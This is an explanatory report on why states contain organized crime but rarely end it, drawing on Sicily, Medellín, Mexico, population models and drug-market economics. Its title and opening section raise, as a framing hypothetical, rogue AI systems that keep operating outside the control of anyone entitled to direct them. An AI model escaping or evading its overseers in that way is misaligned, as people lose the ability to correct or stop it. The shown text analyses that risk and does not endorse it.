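# Why states contain organized crime but rarely eliminate it, and whether rogue AI could be contained the same way

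## What organized crime groups are and what containing them means

An organized crime group is a lasting association that makes money from crime and can use violence or corruption to protect itself. These groups range from neighborhood gangs with a few dozen members to trafficking organizations with many thousands, and they exist in almost every country. Italy, Colombia and Mexico have fought theirs for decades. They have jailed or killed many of the best-known leaders and destroyed some groups, but all three countries still have organized crime.

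Containment means that a state keeps a criminal population, or its power, below some level without ending it. Elimination means ending a group, a trade or a criminal group's rule over a place so that it does not return without some new cause. Researchers who study crime have long asked why states often contain organized crime but rarely eliminate it, and the question now bears on rogue AI. A rogue AI is an AI system that keeps operating outside the control of any person entitled to direct it. If many such systems existed, states might be able to hold their numbers down but not eliminate them. Whether that is likely, or tolerable, depends a good deal on why containment works on criminals where it does, so this report starts with organized crime.

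### Groups, mafias and cartels

The closest thing to an agreed legal definition is in the UN convention against transnational organized crime (United Nations, 2000). It covers a structured group of three or more people that exists for a period of time and acts together to commit at least one serious crime for material benefit. A crime is "serious" if its maximum sentence is four years or more. The negotiators defined the group but not "organized crime" itself, because its elements vary from case to case and change over time, according to *Definition in the Organized Crime Convention* (2018), a teaching module from the UN's drugs and crime office (UNODC). The definition is so broad that three burglars who work together for a season could qualify. The narrower definition above adds the capacity for violence or corruption, because that capacity allows a group to survive police attention.

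A mafia is an organized crime group whose core business is selling or imposing protection. Protection is a paid promise to prevent harm such as theft, cheating by a business partner, or competition from a rival. Extortion is taking payment by threatening the person who pays. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, and Murphy and Vanin (2022) give two reasons in *Organised Crime, State, and the Legitimate Monopoly of Violence*. First, the customer may be paying to avoid the protector's own violence. Second, a protector who does keep thieves away from paying customers sends them toward everyone else, so each new customer gives the neighbors a stronger reason to pay. A shopkeeper who wants to quit then faces both the protector and the redirected thieves.

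Italian law defines a mafia by its method. Article 416 bis of the criminal code, which dates from September 1982, applies when members use intimidation, subjection and the resulting silence to commit crimes or gain control of businesses and public contracts, according to Centro Impastato's *Fighting the Mafia and Organized Crime*.

Scholars disagree about whether protection defines all organized crime. Kumar and Skaperdas (2008), in *On the Economics of Organized Crime*, argue that it does, because a group can live by protection alone, and no group can sell drugs for long without someone to enforce the deals that courts will not. Varese (2025), in *Production, Trade and Governance*, separates making illegal goods, moving them, and governing the people and markets involved. He expects groups that only move goods to use little violence and show no interest in holding territory. Varese's division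 seems more useful for judging what a crackdown has achieved, because it leaves open whether a trafficking group governs anyone.

"Cartel" is the loosest of these words. In economics it means a set of firms that agree on prices, but in the drug business it is the customary name for a large trafficking organization, whether or not it fixes prices.

### The groups in Sicily, Colombia and Mexico

The Sicilian Mafia, or Cosa Nostra, dates at least from the unification of Italy in 1861 and is still active. Avvenire's *Mafia, blitz a Palermo per estorsioni e droga* (2026) reports that in April 2026 police detained 32 people in an operation against the Mafia's Brancaccio district in Palermo, on suspicion of mafia association, extortion, drug trafficking and other offenses. Since the investigation began in 2023, officers had seized seven firearms, three kilograms of hashish and about 13,000 euros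 in cash. Palermo's chief prosecutor, Maurizio De Lucia, said that the organization had kept its armed hold on territory while moving into legal business, where the returns can be better and the risks much lower. Investigators believe that one of the detained men, free since May 2024, had gone back to running the district, according to Sicilia24h's *Blitz antimafia a Palermo*. These are accusations, not verdicts, but if they are true, the group has a hierarchy, an income and a way of taking back its released members.

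International trafficking organizations have operated from Medellín, Colombia, since the 1970s. During the 1990s, the state destroyed the most famous of them, Pablo Escobar's, and then its rival in Cali. Medellín now has more than 350 small gangs, known locally as combos, which occupy nearly every low- and middle-income neighborhood. *Gang rule* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of them do some governing. Its 2019 survey of nearly 7,000 residents and businesses found that the state was the main provider of protection in most of these neighborhoods, but in a third of them residents named the combo as the leading provider of security and dispute resolution. The combos do this in a prosperous city with a capable bureaucracy, so their role is not a sign that the state has collapsed. These findings do not describe Colombia as a whole.

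Mexico's drug trade dates back to the smuggling of opium after the United States prohibited it, and is older than the present cartels. The two largest cartels are the Sinaloa Cartel and its main rival, the Jalisco New Generation Cartel. According to the US Drug Enforcement Administration, cited in TV Azteca's *Nombres y FOTOS de los seis más violentos del CJNG*, the Jalisco group formed around 2011 from the remnants of the Milenio Cartel. Its founder, Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, or "El Mencho", died on 22 February 2026 in an operation by Mexican forces. Infobae's *A seis meses de la muerte de “El Mencho”* (2026) reports that US authorities put the group's membership at 15,000 to 20,000 and say that Oseguera's stepson, Juan Carlos Valencia González, now commands it. Dittmar, Bonello and Asmann (2026), in *US Names El Mencho's Successor*, doubted that the succession was so settled.

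Either way, the group has outlived its founder so far, though seven months is a short time in which to judge. The Overseas Security Advisory Council, a US State Department body, found no large-scale breakup and no major violent struggle for the leadership but saw signs of weakening, according to *OSAC sees no large-scale CJNG breakup after El Mencho’s death*, UA.News' second-hand account of the council's report. Homicides in the state of Jalisco fell by 39.6 percent in the first eight months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, but Jalisco was still among the 11 Mexican states with the most homicides.

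### What can survive a crackdown

A crackdown can hit a criminal trade, an organization or criminal rule and miss the other two, so in each of these places, whether the state won depends on which of the three is meant. A trade is an activity, such as selling cocaine, that anyone with the right contacts can take up. An organization is a particular set of people with a leadership and usually a name. Criminal rule, also called criminal governance, means that a group makes rules for people outside it, settles their disputes and taxes them.

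Criminal groups can govern places where the state is also present. Lessing stresses in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that they almost never control territory the way rebels do. Police can usually enter. Residents vote, pay utility bills and use public clinics, and still know that the local gang is in charge. Using a 2020 survey of 18 Latin American countries, Lessing and his coauthors estimate very roughly that 79 million people live under some form of criminal governance.

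Medellín after Escobar shows that the three can change separately. In the late 1990s a paramilitary leader and drug trafficker known as Don Berna brought the city's combos into a single armed hierarchy and paid them. With one man in command, the homicide rate fell sharply. After Colombia extradited him, the hierarchy collapsed and a war of succession followed. The state had broken an organization, but the combos survived. They turned to protection fees and retail drug sales to replace the money he had paid them, and by Lessing's account their hold over their neighborhoods grew stronger. Another wave of arrests among the city's top crime bosses in 2018–2020 had little effect on the combos' day-to-day rule.

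An official counting captured leaders would have recorded a success in Medellín, but a resident paying the weekly fee would have noticed no improvement. Claims that a state has "defeated" a cartel or a mafia should therefore specify whether it ended the trade, the organization or the group's rule over residents.

### Two models of a criminal population

Containment that lasts for decades looks like an equilibrium, a population level at which gains and losses balance. An equilibrium is stable if the population gradually returns to it after a shock. Two simple models illustrate how much depends on where recruits come from. Their numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real group.

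Suppose first that recruits arrive from outside at a fixed rate, however large or small the group is. Each year 1,000 people enter because the money is good. Each year arrest, death and retirement remove 10 percent of the members. A group of 10,000 then loses 1,000 people and gains 1,000, and stays where it is. In general the population settles at

*N* = *I* / *r*

where *I* is the yearly inflow and *r* is the removal rate, the share of members lost each year.

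If the state doubles the removal rate to 20 percent, the group loses 2,000 members in the first year, gains 1,000 and falls to 9,000. The next year it loses 1,800, gains another 1,000 and falls to 8,200. Removals fall as the group shrinks, but recruitment stays at 1,000 a year, so the decline slows and membership levels off at 5,000. During the early years, the police may well think they are on the way to eliminating the group. Even if the state removed every existing member each year, that year's 1,000 recruits would remain.

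A one-time sweep shrinks the group only temporarily. If police jail half of the original 10,000 members in one night and then go back to removing 10 percent a year, the group regains half of its losses in about seven years and eventually returns to nearly 10,000. Cutting the inflow from 1,000 to 500 new members a year eventually halves the group, as doubling the removal rate does.

In the second model, members recruit members, and every 100 bring in 11 new people a year. If the state removes 7 of every 100 members a year, the group grows by 4 percent a year. If it removes 12, the group shrinks by 1 percent a year and eventually disappears, because fewer members bring in fewer recruits. The threshold is 11 removals per 100 members a year, whatever the group's starting size.

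| Members removed each year | Fixed inflow of 1,000 a year | 11 recruits per 100 members |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | settles near 14,300 | grows, doubling in about 18 years |
| 10% | settles at 10,000 | grows, doubling in about 70 years |
| 12% | settles near 8,300 | shrinks, halving in about 69 years |
| 20% | settles at 5,000 | shrinks, halving in about 7 years |

The same policy can therefore fail to eliminate organized crime in one model and succeed in the other. In the right-hand column, a state that removes 12 percent a year makes progress toward elimination, but finishing would take longer than a human lifetime.

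An annual removal rate of 10 percent or more is plausible. Kumar and Skaperdas cite data on a Chicago drug-selling gang in which 7 percent of members died each year, not counting arrests or departures. If the Jalisco cartel lost a tenth of its reported 15,000 to 20,000 members each year, it would need 1,500 to 2,000 recruits a year to stay the same size.

The second model has no size at which the group naturally stabilizes, so it does not easily explain decades of containment. To do so, its rates have to change with the group's size. Perhaps the police remove 12 in every 100 members when the group is large enough to alarm voters and only 7 when it is not. The group then grows until it causes alarm and shrinks until the alarm passes, so its size stays within a range. The top of that range is a ceiling, a level of criminal power beyond which the state's response, or the group's own interest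 in avoiding that response, stops further growth.

Real cases have elements of both models. In the Chicago gang, enforcers inside the organization recruited the street sellers, much as in the second model. In one Marseille housing estate that Varese discusses, local youngsters took over the drug market after key members of the older group that ran it went to prison, which is closer to the first. The choice of model may also depend on whether one is counting participants in a trade or members of an organization. A person can enter the cocaine trade wherever there is a supplier and a customer, but joining the Sicilian Mafia requires the consent of existing members. If so, an organization could die out under pressure that leaves the trade about as large as before.

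Four explanations of why containment is so common disagree partly over which of these pictures is right:

- On the first view, demand for illegal goods keeps producing new suppliers, so that arrests open vacancies and profits fill them. This is the fixed inflow of the first model.
- On the second, criminal groups last because they govern, and the order they provide brings them income, recruits and some shelter from the police. Either model could fit, with rates that the group itself helps to set.
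- The third puts the cause in the state, whose officials could push further but stop at containment because going on would cost too much or because they gain from the arrangement. That fits the second model, with a removal rate that rises and falls with the threat.
- According to the fourth, the right laws can destroy a criminal organization, and groups survive where states lack those laws or fail to use them. This view needs the second model, and a state able to keep removals above the threshold for long enough.

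## The view that demand keeps producing new suppliers

When police arrest a drug dealer, his customers still want the drug and his supplier still needs someone to sell it. On the demand view, states contain organized crime but don't end it because buyers' money draws in new sellers to replace those arrested.

This makes the trade even harder to shrink than in the fixed-inflow model, because recruitment rises with the number of vacancies. If customers buy enough to employ 10,000 people, a state that removes 10 percent of the workforce each year opens 1,000 jobs, and one that removes 20 percent opens 2,000. The trade can fill those jobs as long as enough people will take the work at the pay on offer. Pay has to rise to cover the greater risk, which makes the drug more expensive, so the size of the trade depends largely on how buyers respond to the price.

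### How enforcement can raise spending on drugs

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, start from a seller's costs. Let *c* be the cost of producing and delivering a unit of the drug, *A* the amount the seller spends on avoiding the police, *p* the chance that police catch the unit on its way, and *F* the penalty, in money, if they do. The seller pays *c* + *A* on everything he ships and *F* on the share *p*, but he earns money only on the share that arrives, 1 − *p*. Each unit sold therefore costs him

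(*c* + *A* + *pF*) / (1 − *p*)

In this model, anyone can enter the trade, so competition keeps the price at that cost. Suppose *c* + *A* is $80 and the only penalty is losing the goods. The price is then $100 if police seize a fifth of shipments and $120, or 20 percent more, if they seize a third.

The effect on buyers depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is the percentage change in the quantity bought for each 1 percent rise in price. Demand is inelastic when *e* lies between 0 and −1, meaning that purchases fall by a smaller percentage than the price rises. For small changes,

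% change in spending ≈ (1 + *e*) × % change in price

With an elasticity of −0.5, a price 1.2 times as high multiplies the quantity by 1.2^−0.5, or 0.913. Total spending is then 1.2 × 0.913, or 1.095 times what it was. Customers buy about 9 percent less and spend about 10 percent more. Other elasticities give different results for the same 20 percent price rise:

| Elasticity | Quantity bought | Total spending |
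|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | down 4% | up 15% |
| −0.5 | down 9% | up 10% |
| −1 | down 17% | unchanged |
| −1.5 | down 24% | down 9% |

In a competitive trade, the extra spending only covers extra costs, such as more drivers, more bribes and more crops to replace the lost ones, and doesn't add to profit. In the example, sellers have to ship 125 units to deliver 100 when police seize a fifth, and 137 units to deliver 91 when police seize a third. Farmers therefore grow more of the drug even though users consume less. Becker and colleagues point out that sellers who escape arrest do better than before, because the price now covers the losses of those who are arrested.

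Elimination looks very expensive on these assumptions. To halve consumption at an elasticity of −0.5, the state would have to quadruple the price, and customers would spend twice as much. To cut consumption by 90 percent, it would have to raise the price a hundredfold, and spending would rise tenfold.

No real market would follow the formula that far, since addicts run out of money. Becker and colleagues concede that nobody has reliable estimates of the elasticity, because prices and quantities in illegal markets are hard to observe. The available estimates center on about −0.5 but vary widely, and the theory of addiction that Becker and colleagues use implies that users respond more in the long run than in the short run. If the long-run elasticity is more negative than −1, the result reverses, and sustained enforcement would shrink both the trade's sales and its income.

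It is also unclear whether tougher enforcement raises drug prices. Prohibition makes drugs far more expensive than they would be in a legal market, but *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* (Pollack and Reuter, 2014) found little evidence that more arrests, prison or seizures raise prices further, though the studies were few and had serious problems. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) reports that a dealer's risk of prison in the United States rose fivefold or more over about 25 years while cocaine and heroin prices fell. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that extra risk raises prices, but it fits better with the claim about replacement, since new dealers kept coming without a higher price to attract them.

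### From the coca farm to the street

The effect of a seizure also depends on where police make it. Cocaine is cheap near the farm, and most of the final price covers the time and risk of the people who later move and sell it. Suppose a gram ready to leave Colombia costs a round $2 to replace. If police seize a fifth of exports, each gram that gets through costs $2.50, and if they seize a third, it costs $3. A pure gram cost about $135 in small purchases in the United States in 2006, so the extra 50 cents would have raised the street price by less than half a percent. The same increase in seizures produced a 20 percent rise in the earlier example because the whole cost of the drug was at risk in that case.

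For this reason, Reuter and Kleiman concluded in *Risks and Prices* (1986) that greater risks for importers and high-level distributors would have only modest effects on the retail prices of marijuana and cocaine. Police could put pressure on street dealers instead, but there are many of them, and few sales to users happen in public. They judged that enforcement had been much more effective at restricting heroin use.

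Their argument works best if each later dealer adds a fixed number of dollars to the price he paid. If dealers add a percentage instead, perhaps because a robbery costs them more when their stock is worth more, a small increase near the source becomes a larger one on the street. During a shortage, US street prices rose by an amount between the two. Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo (2019), in *Scarcity without Leviathan*, report that the price of a pure gram rose from $40 in 2006 to $68 in 2009 in purchases of 10 to 50 grams, and from about $135 to about $185 in purchases of two grams or less. Adding the same $28 would have raised the street price to $163, and a proportional increase would have raised it to about $230. So losses near the source can raise street prices, but this increase came only after Colombia's supply, net of seizures, had fallen by about 60 percent.

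Scarcity may not even raise the price farmers get for coca leaf. The journalist Tom Wainwright, quoted in Fox News' *Mexican drug lord 'El Mencho' killed, Americans warned of escalating cartel violence*, argues that years of fighting have left one trafficking group as the only buyer in many coca-growing regions. Farmers there can't sell to anyone else when leaf is scarce, so the group can hold its costs down.

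### The growth of cocaine and the collapse of Afghan opium

The world produced about 4,100 tons of cocaine in 2024 (plausible range 3,800 to 4,700), more than four times as much as in 2014, according to UNODC's *Trends in coca cultivation and cocaine manufacture*. Coca covered a record 385,100 hectares, almost three times the 2014 area, though growth in cultivation slowed from 35 percent in 2021 to 2 percent in 2024. UNODC's *Long-term trends in cocaine use and related treatment* estimates that about 25 million people used cocaine in 2024, or 0.47 percent of those aged 15 to 64.

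Police also seized more cocaine than ever. UNODC's *Cocaine manufacture and seizures* shows that seizures broadly kept pace with production, and that South America's share of them rose from 40 percent in 1998 to 64 percent in 2024. A larger crop gives police more to find, so the parallel rise does not prove that seizures are useless. But the amount left for users may have quadrupled between 2015 and 2024, according to UNODC's *Global cocaine market*.

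Demand may explain why the cocaine trade survives, but it does not seem to explain all of the trade's fourfold growth. The number of users rose more slowly than the supply, and wholesale prices recently fell in several important transit countries. If rising demand had been the main cause, prices would more likely have gone up. Some of the growth began with a government program. Campo and Maggio (2025), in *The Impact of Drug trafficking on Violence and Economic Well-being*, find that coca production rose considerably after Colombia unexpectedly announced a crop-substitution program in 2014, presumably because farmers planted more coca in the hope of being paid to give it up.

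Afghan opium is the best recent evidence against quick replacement. The Afghan government began enforcing a ban in 2022, and production there fell by 95 percent in 2023. UNODC's research chief told a United Nations (2026) briefing that other countries increased their output a little but did not fill the gap. In 2025, global production was 2,100 tons, still more than 70 percent below its 2022 level, according to UNODC's *List of findings*. A state with enough control over its farmland can evidently sharply reduce a drug crop, even one that has supplied most of the world.

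It is too early to tell whether buyers will go without. UNODC expects Afghan stocks to last until the end of 2026, with a major shortage in 2027. Its main worry is that dealers will replace heroin with synthetic opioids, which don't require fields. Nitazenes, one family of these drugs, have caused hundreds of deaths in Western and Central Europe since late 2022. In the Middle East, the new Syrian authorities have dismantled large laboratories making captagon, an amphetamine pill, and some users may be moving to methamphetamine. If such substitution spreads, the demand view will have held for opioids and stimulants in general, even though it failed for opium and captagon.

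### Seizures in Colombia and killings in Mexico

If seizures raise the total income from cocaine, and no court protects that income, armed groups have more to fight over. Castillo and colleagues tested this in Mexico, which had become the main route into the United States after American authorities tightened enforcement in the Caribbean.

In 2006 Colombia began to concentrate on seizing shipments and destroying laboratories rather than on eradicating coca. Its annual seizures rose from 127 tons to 203 tons by 2009. Mexico's homicide rate almost tripled between 2005 and 2010, but its president, Felipe Calderón, had also started his own campaign against the cartels, so the two trends alone are weak evidence that the seizures led to the killings. Castillo and colleagues therefore compared months from December 2006 to December 2010. The amount Colombian police seize varies from month to month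 for reasons that should have nothing to do with Mexico, so if killings in Mexico rise in the months when Colombia seizes more, scarcity of cocaine is the likely cause.

A 10 percent increase in monthly cocaine seizures in Colombia raised Mexico's homicide rate by about 0.6 to 0.9 percent, and by 1.2 to 1.6 percent in the fifth of municipalities closest to the US border. Among municipalities with a cartel, the additional violence appeared only where at least two operated, which is consistent with cartels fighting over income. With some further assumptions, Castillo and colleagues attribute 10 to 14 percent of the rise in Mexican homicides between 2006 and 2009 to the fall in Colombian supply, so most of the rise must have had other causes.

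The monthly link between seizures and killings is better supported than the claim that scarcity made the cartels richer. Colombia's net cocaine supply fell by about 60 percent, while the US street price rose by 37 percent. If American sales had fallen as far as Colombian supply, total spending would have dropped by nearly half. Stocks and cocaine from Peru and Bolivia probably filled part of the gap, and production estimates are rough. Still, the test did not measure the cartels' income, so the claim that it rose depends on the theory.

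To explain this violence, the theory also has to drop perfect competition, because Becker's sellers earn no profit on average and would have little reason to fight a war over a route. In Castillo and Kronick's model, from *The Logic of Violence in Drug War* (2020), traffickers do earn profits, seizures can increase them, and higher profits fuel violence. A larger supply of cocaine can also increase violence. Campo and Maggio found that homicide rose along Colombian trafficking routes between 2011 and 2021 as more cocaine moved through them. Both results make sense if violence rises with the money to be made, since a shortage raises the price of the cocaine that reaches Mexico and a bigger harvest puts more of it on a Colombian route.

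### What legalization does to illegal sellers

If demand sustains illegal sellers, letting legal firms meet that demand should put many of those sellers out of business. The United States has tried both allowing and banning alcohol sales. After Prohibition began in 1920, most of the legal producers left the trade. Becker and colleagues describe how they were replaced by firms that were better at supplying illegal bars and at evading or bribing the police. Demand from drinkers kept the trade going even though almost all of the suppliers changed.

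The repeal of Prohibition in 1933 brought back licensed brewers and distillers. Skill at bribery gave bootleggers little advantage once customers could buy liquor in a shop. Some people went on making untaxed liquor, but bootlegging never regained its former scale. Repeal is good evidence that legal competition can destroy an illegal trade, but weaker evidence about what happens to crime overall, because it came in the middle of the Depression, when much else was changing.

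Becker and colleagues argue that a state could legalize a drug and tax it until it costs almost as much as it did under prohibition. In the example above, illegal sellers cannot cover their costs below $120. If licensed firms sell at $119 with the tax included, customers have no reason to buy illegally, consumption stays about the same, and the treasury collects the tax. The state still has to police untaxed sellers. The argument also assumes that legalization would not greatly increase the number of people who want the drug, and the evidence on that is unclear.

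Cannabis provides a more recent test. Gavrilova, Kamada and Zoutman (2019), in *Is Legal Pot Crippling Mexican Drug Trafficking Organisations?*, studied how crime changed as US states introduced medical marijuana laws at different times. Violent crime fell in states bordering Mexico, by 13 percent on average according to The Observer's *Legal marijuana cuts violence says US study* (2018). The fall was greatest within 350 kilometers of the border and for crimes related to drug trafficking. When an inland state passed such a law, crime also fell in the nearest border state. A change in local policing could explain a fall in the state that passed the law, but not easily one in another state on the smuggling route.

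Only four US states border Mexico, so the result depends on very few changes in the law, and another event in one of those states could explain much of it. The study measures crime in the United States. It supports the claim that Mexican traffickers lost business there, but does not measure how much income they lost or whether they became weaker in Mexico.

### What groups do when they lose a market

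A common objection to legalization is that criminals who can no longer sell one thing will find another source of income, and they often do. Some New York Mafia families that had made money from bootlegging carried on for decades after repeal through gambling, loan-sharking and control of labor unions. Medellín's combos also found new income when Don Berna's payments stopped. In Mexico, criminal groups have extorted avocado growers and stolen fuel from pipelines. *Fueling Organized Crime* (Battiston, Daniele and colleagues, 2022) connects the fuel thefts to the government's war on drugs, so heavily enforced prohibition can also push groups into new lines of business.

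The objection is right that a group can survive losing a market, but it tends to overstate how much income the group can recover. A group that could make as much from extortion as from drugs would probably already be extorting more. Suppose 100 men can earn $10 million a year by smuggling or $6 million by extorting shops. They smuggle until legal competition ends that business, then switch to extortion and earn $4 million a year less. Some of them may leave, and the group has less to spend on guns and bribes.

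A state that reduces a group's drug income could increase the harm done to residents if the group turns to extortion instead. A drug customer chooses to buy, whereas a shopkeeper who pays extortion gets little or nothing for the money. Such a rise in harm does not seem to have happened in the American border states, where robberies fell along with homicides and assaults, according to the 2015 draft of the cannabis study by Gavrilova and colleagues. But traffickers who took up extortion would most likely have done so in Mexico, which these crime figures do not cover.

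### Why demand does not explain large organizations

Cocaine sellers need not have thousands of members, even if steady demand guarantees that someone will sell the drug. Peter Reuter made this point in *Disorganized Crime* (1983), a study of illegal betting and loan-sharking in New York. He found many small, fairly short-lived businesses rather than the Mafia monopoly of the popular image. Illegal firms have good reasons to stay small. Every additional employee is a possible informer, police can seize whatever the firm owns, and the owner cannot borrow from a bank or sue a partner who cheats him.

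Becker and colleagues also take a demand elasticity near −0.5 as evidence against a pure monopoly in the drug market. At that elasticity, a monopolist could earn more by selling less. A 20 percent price rise would increase its revenue by about 10 percent and leave it with less to produce. It would keep raising the price until sales fell by a larger percentage than the price rose. The estimate is still consistent with one group dominating a border crossing or a coca-growing valley, because traffickers elsewhere would limit what that group could charge.

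Becker and colleagues argue that police raise the price more by putting pressure on small, young and financially weak sellers, because those sellers are closest to giving up. Pressure on large, efficient groups cuts their profits but may do little to reduce consumption. A government that wants to reduce cocaine use might therefore choose different targets from one that wants to weaken cartels.

Hundreds of small smuggling firms could supply American cocaine users without any organization as large as the Jalisco cartel, and each firm would be harder for the police to notice. The cartel's size must therefore have some other advantage, perhaps that it helps protect its people and routes from rivals, thieves and the police.

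## The view that criminal groups last because they govern

A cocaine dealer can't take thieves or cheats to court, so anyone strong enough to punish them can sell him that service. They can often sell it to shopkeepers and farmers too, if the courts serve them badly. On the governance view, criminal groups last because they provide this kind of order. Arrests remove the people who provide it, but dealers and residents still need it, and residents who rely on a gang have less reason to help the police.

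Skaperdas (2001), in *The political economy of organized crime*, traces that need to prohibition, to the collapse or replacement of governments, and to some communities' geographic or social distance from the people who run the state. No government can eliminate all of these conditions, so he concludes that the struggle to control organized crime never ends.

### Protection as a business in Sicily

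The sociologist Diego Gambetta gave this view its best-known form in his 1993 book *The Sicilian Mafia*, which treats the Mafia as an industry selling protection. Skaperdas quotes Gambetta's list of the Mafia's customers, which includes landowners, orange growers, doctors and shopkeepers as well as purse snatchers and drug traffickers. In one of Gambetta's examples, a butcher and a man with an animal to sell each expect the other to cheat, so both pay a percentage to a third man who guarantees the deal. The guarantor needs a reputation for punishing anyone who breaks the deal.

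Sicily abolished feudalism between 1812 and 1840. Many more people then owned land, but no police force could protect it. Landlords often lived elsewhere, and their tenants would not risk much to defend someone else's property. Guards who had patrolled the feudal estates offered their services to the new owners. At first they competed, with each Mafia family in its own territory, and later they formed coalitions.

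A reputation for violence is also useful in other markets. By the 1960s, according to a passage from Reuter that Skaperdas quotes, the American Mafia had mostly stopped running betting and loan-sharking and sold services to the people who did. A bookmaker who made regular payments to a mafioso was protected against other gangsters and against customers who refused to pay. This may explain why Reuter found so many small illegal firms in New York even though the city had five Mafia families. The families could sell protection to these firms without taking them over.

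### Why a stronger state may not displace a mafia

If a mafia fills a gap left by the state, better police and courts should drive it out. Anderson and Bandiera's *From Wild West to the Godfather* sets out a model in which this may fail. Owners have property of different values, thieves choose whom to attack, and enforcers sell protection. An owner without protection keeps his property with probability

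1 / (1 + *θB* / *M*)

where *B* is the number of thieves attacking unprotected property, *M* is the number of unprotected owners and *θ* measures how good the thieves are at finding and taking it. Suppose *θ* is 1 and 100 thieves face 400 unprotected owners. Each owner has an 80 percent chance of keeping his property. If 200 of them buy protection and all the thieves turn to the other 200, that chance falls to 67 percent. In the full model some thieves would give up or attack protected property instead, so the fall would be smaller.

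Enforcers who form a coalition can limit their own number and charge more. Anderson and Bandiera assume that the coalition leaves prices to its members, so the members have no agreed price to undercut. The coalition also keeps hangers-on whom it can put to work if outsiders try to enter the business. It always gains by paying at least a few thieves to attack people who have not bought protection, because the attacks bring in more customers. In the model, the coalition therefore provides real protection and also practices extortion.

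Protection diverts thieves to poor people. A capable state that offered protection and cared about all its residents would take this into account, while a mafia has no reason to. If both protected the same share of property, the state would therefore guard it less heavily. The owners of the most valuable property may then prefer the mafia, leaving the state with the other customers. Anderson and Bandiera call this cream skimming and compare it to the growth of gated communities.

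They also accept that a strong enough state could regulate or eliminate private enforcers. The model can explain why better public protection might not win over a mafia's customers, but not why a ban would fail. Italy's ban on mafia association has not ended the Mafia.

### Where the Sicilian Mafia took hold

If Gambetta is right, the early Mafia should have been strongest in towns where people had a lot to protect and little help from the state. Oriana Bandiera tested part of this in a 2003 paper on land reform. She argued that protecting one landowner diverts thieves to others, so dividing the land among more owners increased competition for protection and made it more profitable to sell. In her data from nineteenth-century Sicily, the Mafia was more active in towns where land was more divided.

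Arcangelo Dimico, Alessia Isopi and Ola Olsson proposed a different source of demand for the Mafia's services in 2017. Foreign demand for Sicilian lemons and oranges rose after physicians learned that citrus fruit cured scurvy. The crop was valuable and easy to steal, and growers also needed intermediaries to deal with exporters. The researchers used a parliamentary inquiry of 1881–1886 that covered towns across the island, and found a strong link between citrus growing and the presence of the Mafia. The link remained after they allowed for other differences between the towns.

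Both results fit the protection theory, but a gang that only extorted would also have gone where the money was. Neither correlation shows whether lemon growers paid a gang to protect them from thieves or to keep the gang itself from harming them.

Daron Acemoglu, Giuseppe De Feo and Giacomo De Luca found that the Mafia also had customers who wanted force to use against farm workers. A severe drought in 1893 helped spread the Peasant Fasci, socialist organizations that demanded better terms for these workers. Landowners, estate managers and local politicians turned to the Mafia to resist the Fasci. The drought hit some towns harder than others for reasons unrelated to the Mafia, so the economists could use rainfall to estimate the effect of the Fasci on the Mafia. They found that the Fasci led to a stronger Mafia presence in 1900. Rainfall before and after the crisis had no such effect, which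 makes it less likely that dry towns simply attracted the Mafia.

The same study found that towns with a stronger Mafia in 1900 had lower literacy, fewer public goods and less political competition in the following decades. The effects after 1960 were weaker and less certain. A mafia that arises because the state is weak may help keep the state weak, which would explain why the mafia outlasts the conditions that produced it.

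### How a gang governs a neighborhood

The most detailed modern evidence of how gangs rule comes from Medellín, where Blattman and colleagues interviewed 140 members of 79 criminal groups, along with residents, police and officials. A typical gang there, or combo, has 15 to 40 salaried members and makes most of its money by selling drugs from one or two corners.

A combo sets rules, above all against theft and disorder on its streets. When neighbors quarrel, it hears the dispute and decides who pays. One community leader said that people who fight owe the combo 100,000 to 500,000 pesos, whoever started it, and that a woman who stole her neighbor's plants would have to replace them and pay a fine. The combo can back its decisions with force, sometimes as residents want, such as by expelling an abusive husband from the neighborhood. But it may favor whoever hired it or has friends in it, and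 residents have few ways to hold it to account. Elsewhere in Latin America, criminal groups also impose curfews and interfere in elections, according to *Varieties of Criminal Governance in Latin American Democracies*.

Many combos collect a weekly fee that residents call a *vacuna*, or vaccine. Among those who pay, the median is about $1 for a household and $2 for a business, or roughly 3 percent of the business's profits, compared with about 6 percent for municipal taxes. Although 85 percent of people in the 2019 survey said the combo collected fees in their neighborhood, only a quarter of businesses and a tenth of residents there said they paid.

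The survey also asked how often the state and the combo responded to 17 common problems. On a scale from 0 for never to 1 for always, the state averaged 0.41 and the combos 0.34, with large differences by type of problem:

| Problem | State | Combo |
|---|---|---|
| Someone refuses to pay a large debt | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Someone is mugged on the street | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Two drunks fight on the street | 0.54 | 0.40 |
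| Someone is making noise | 0.43 | 0.19 |

Respondents also found the combo quicker and easier to reach. Most city offices close at night and on Colombia's many holidays, but the combo is always available.

The latest estimate, from *Criminal Governance in Latin America* (Uribe, Lessing and colleagues, 2025), is that 77 to 101 million Latin Americans live with such arrangements. It replaces the rough figure of 79 million and is based on the 14 percent of survey respondents who said that local criminal groups provided order or reduced crime. The survey question probably misses people whose local gang takes their money and gives them nothing, as El Salvador's gangs mostly did, so the number living under some kind of criminal control could be higher.

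### How prison gangs gain power outside

Prison can strengthen a gang's rule over people who are still free. The economist David Skarbek described this in Los Angeles, where the Mexican Mafia, a prison gang, collects money from Hispanic street gangs that sell drugs. Dealers expect to spend time in the county jails, where the gang can protect or attack them, so they pay while they are free. Because the gang profits from their sales, it enforces deals and settles disputes among them. Skarbek drew on federal indictments and other legal documents, which cover the cases that prosecutors chose to bring.

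A higher risk of arrest makes this threat more powerful, because a dealer who is sure to go to jail has more to fear from the gang that controls it. Control from prison also complicates the removal rate in the population models, because a jailed leader who still gives orders has not left the organization. *Civilian Alternatives to Policing* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2022) reports that many high- and middle-ranking leaders in Medellín continue to direct street operations from prison.

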